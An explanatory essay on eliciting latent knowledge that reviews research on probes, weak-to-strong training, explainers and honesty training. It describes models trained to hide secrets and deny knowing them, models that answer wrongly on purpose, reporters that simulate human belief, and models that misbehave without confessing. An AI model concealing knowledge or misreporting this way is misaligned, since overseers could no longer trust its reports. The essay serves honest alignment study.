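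ARC then moved from training reporters to looking for the reasons behind a network's predictions, which it also hoped to use to detect tampering. In November 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published an attempt to formalise these reasons as heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone finds a connection between them.

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested a related skill by estimating how often small language models would produce very rare outputs. They could check the estimates by running the models on a huge number of inputs. In this test, methods that searched for inputs likely to cause these outputs did better than methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity, the kind of reasoning ARC prefers.

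### Searching for truth without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid human answers altogether. They introduced contrast-consistent search in 2022 for yes-or-no questions. The method takes a question, adds "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and records a language model's internal activity on each. A probe turns these records into two probabilities, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$, that the respective statements are true. Training then adjusts the probe to minimise

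$$\big[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\big]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalizes giving 0.5 to both.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe's accuracy was about four percentage points higher than that of the models' own answers. The researchers scored the probe against known correct answers. They also needed outside information to decide which of its two outputs meant "true", because swapping them doesn't change the loss when the probabilities add up to 1.

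In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that a probe can satisfy the formula without detecting knowledge. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, a probe has zero loss if it gives $p^{+} = 1$ and $p^{-} = 0$ when the feature is present and the reverse when it is absent. When the researchers added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probe often learned to tell these words apart. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it could learn her opinion instead of the right answer.

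The experiment with Alice is especially relevant to the SmartVault, because a consistent account of what someone believes satisfies the formula as well as a consistent account of what is true. The banana result could have been an artefact of an odd prompt, but the Alice result is harder to explain that way because people's opinions appear throughout the text that language models learn from.

### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

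Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues built "quirky" language models to test how probes perform when a model's output is wrong. They trained each model to answer correctly when the question contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. They then trained probes on the questions containing "Alice" and tested them on those containing "Bob".

Probes in the middle layers of the networks usually found the right answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train the probe. Accuracy here means how well the scores ranked true statements above false ones.

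This is encouraging because the probes still worked on cases unlike those in their training. But the researchers also knew the answers to the hard questions, and they had trained the models to switch between two ways of answering. The networks may have kept the correct answer in a form that was easy to read out because they would need it the next time Alice's name appeared. Probes might not find the answer as easily in a predictor that had never answered questions in human terms.

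Another group at OpenAI, again including Collin Burns, tested whether a strong model copies the mistakes of a weaker teacher. In their 2023 work on weak-to-strong generalisation, they first trained a weak model on correct answers. They then used its imperfect answers to train a stronger model, and compared the result with the same strong model trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

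$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{teacher}}$$

For example, if the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 per cent and the strong model trained on correct answers 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on a range of language tasks when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when training also rewarded it for keeping to its own confident answers. Simple training recovered only about 10 per cent when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Larger students also agreed less with their teachers' mistakes, even though training rewarded them for matching the teachers' labels.

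The design is more relevant to the choice between the two reporters than most others, because a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would recover none of the gap. The teacher stands in for people whose labels contain mistakes. It was often wrong, but the researchers had the correct answers. They warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than their students imitated a small model's errors. GPT-4's training data also included a lot of human text about similar tasks, which might have made the correct answers unusually easy to draw out.

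### Secrets that researchers planted

More recent experiments have turned to models that conceal what they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes the word itself.
- Another follows an instruction that appears in its prompt in coded form, such as to reply in three sentences, but never reveals the instruction.
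- The third gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers first confirmed that each model used its secret. They then had another language model, the auditor, guess the secret using various techniques. The auditor got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

The most effective techniques did not require access to the models' internals. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In another, they had the model continue the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret might not apply. Showing the auditor words or features extracted from the model's internal activity also helped, but less.

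Cywiński and colleagues took care not to make the secrets artificially easy to find. In two of the datasets, they added ten unrelated conversations for every one involving the secret. But they had chosen every secret, so they could tell at once whether the auditor was right. The secrets were also easy for people to put into words, which isn't true of whatever a model might know about a failing turbine.

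A method that works on a secret that researchers planted in a model may fail on one that arises in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues found this with their detector for incorrect programs.

### Trained explainers

A more ambitious approach is to train a language model to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced one such system, LatentQA, in 2024. Adam Karvonen and colleagues extended the idea with Activation Oracles, which they trained on a wider range of tasks. They compared Activation Oracles with earlier methods on four tasks, including finding planted secrets, and reported that the oracles did best on three. They could again score the explanations because they knew what they had put into the models.

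*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the model, instead of a separate explainer, to report what the model knows. The persona can draw directly on the model's internal states, and the paper cites earlier work in which models explained their own computations better than other models could.

Both kinds of explainer are reporters in Christiano's sense, so they can fail in the same way. Developers train explainers on questions the developers can already answer, and an explainer could learn to say what a well-informed researcher would expect. Connecting an explainer directly to the model's internal activity makes honest translation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

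*MechELK* (2026) tries to guard against this with causal tests. The method locates internal features that seem to contain the relevant knowledge, checks whether changing them has the expected effects, and then uses them to draw the knowledge out. The paper reports identifying latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Somebody must have known the right answer to count the model's answer as wrong. Causal tests still improve on a probe that only finds a correlation, because they help show whether the model uses the feature, which is one of Christiano's criteria for knowledge.

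### Training for honesty

Developers can also reward honest answers directly. In late 2025 OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 to add a "confession" to its answer, a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on how honest it seemed to a judge, so admitting to a bad answer did not reduce the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in about 4 per cent of cases on average. The testers designed the situations and could recognise the misbehaviour, so the result is evidence about faults a judge can detect.

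In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to train honesty with feedback they know is flawed. They attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, so that the model can learn how its behaviour should depend on who is judging. When they use the model, they describe an ideal evaluator, hoping that the model will draw on knowledge it held back from weaker evaluators.

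In one experiment, the model saw a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and had to decide whether the answer was right. If the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, with $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. A label described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers used a label the model had never seen, for an evaluator who can't be swayed at all.

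The rate at which the model wrongly agreed fell to 21.6 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent after training without labels. Accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent. These figures are averages over nine training runs with sharply different results. The model learned to follow the label in six runs and remained sycophantic in the other three.

The model didn't have to extrapolate far, because it already earned more for the truth than for agreeing whenever $s$ was below 1. Harris and colleagues also needed to know the correct sums to calculate the rewards. In the SmartVault, nobody could calculate such a reward for the cases that matter, and a model might interpret "an ideal evaluator" as a person who is very hard to fool.

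In their other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled for slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent when trained without labels. The original model, before training on the slanted articles, was even-handed 82.0 per cent of the time, so the labels undid only part of the harm.

### Is there a separate problem to solve?

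Some critics think ELK turns into one of two other problems. If the owner wants to know what is really in the vault, even where the predictor is mistaken, someone has to discover the truth independently, which amounts to automating science. If the owner wants to know only what the predictor believes, someone has to interpret the network.

These critics point out that a reporter can consistently apply a wrong translation. More labelled cases would soon rule out most translations that fit only by luck, but no number of easy cases will rule out one that renders "the diamond is there" as "people will believe that the diamond is there".

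The reporter could instead be trained on the answers of interpretability experts, who could explain small parts of the network and trace each concept from when it first appears in training. Christiano and colleagues accept much of this. They regard interpretability and the training of reporters as extremely closely related, because both need a rule for choosing between interpretations. If human concepts correspond only to very complicated combinations of internal values, a researcher can also see structure in a network that isn't there. The proposal is a good reason to work on interpretability, but researchers would still need a way to choose between the translator and the simulator.

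A more philosophical objection is that there may be no fact about what a network believes. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained to recognise true statements did poorly on negated versions of similar statements, so the probes had probably detected something other than belief. The network may contain only correlations, some of which researchers choose to call beliefs.

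Christiano and colleagues discuss a case of this sort. An AI explains influenza by viruses, while its overseers explain it by miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether there was miasma in the room. "Yes" might be the best answer, since people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. But if a terrorist had poisoned the guests, "yes" would be misleading. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a method to settle such questions. They think existing methods fail in much clearer cases, such as a stolen diamond, where there is little doubt about what the predictor knows.

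This reply is reasonable for concrete events with visible effects. It helps less when an overseer wants to know whether a plan will leave a company dependent on one supplier, because the model may forecast prices well without containing anything that matches "dependent".

### How strict the standard should be

Critics can also object that one far-fetched counterexample is a poor reason to reject a method, since the breaker never has to show that real networks would behave as described. Engineers don't require a bridge to survive every imaginable load. The quirky models and the weak-to-strong experiments suggest that honest reporting may be easier to obtain in practice than in the worst case.

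Christiano and colleagues chose the strict standard because they feared a method might work up to human level and fail soon after, leaving no time to find another. They also thought it would speed up research, since they could test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 per cent that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

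An overseer who must decide before anyone finds a solution can still use imperfect reporters. Christiano and his co-authors would train many reporters with different penalties, labels and designs, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator typically fails by saying that all is well when people would think so, so even one alarming answer is worth taking seriously. The rule would stop working if training rewarded any reporter for raising alarms, and it would give no warning if every reporter had learned to simulate people.
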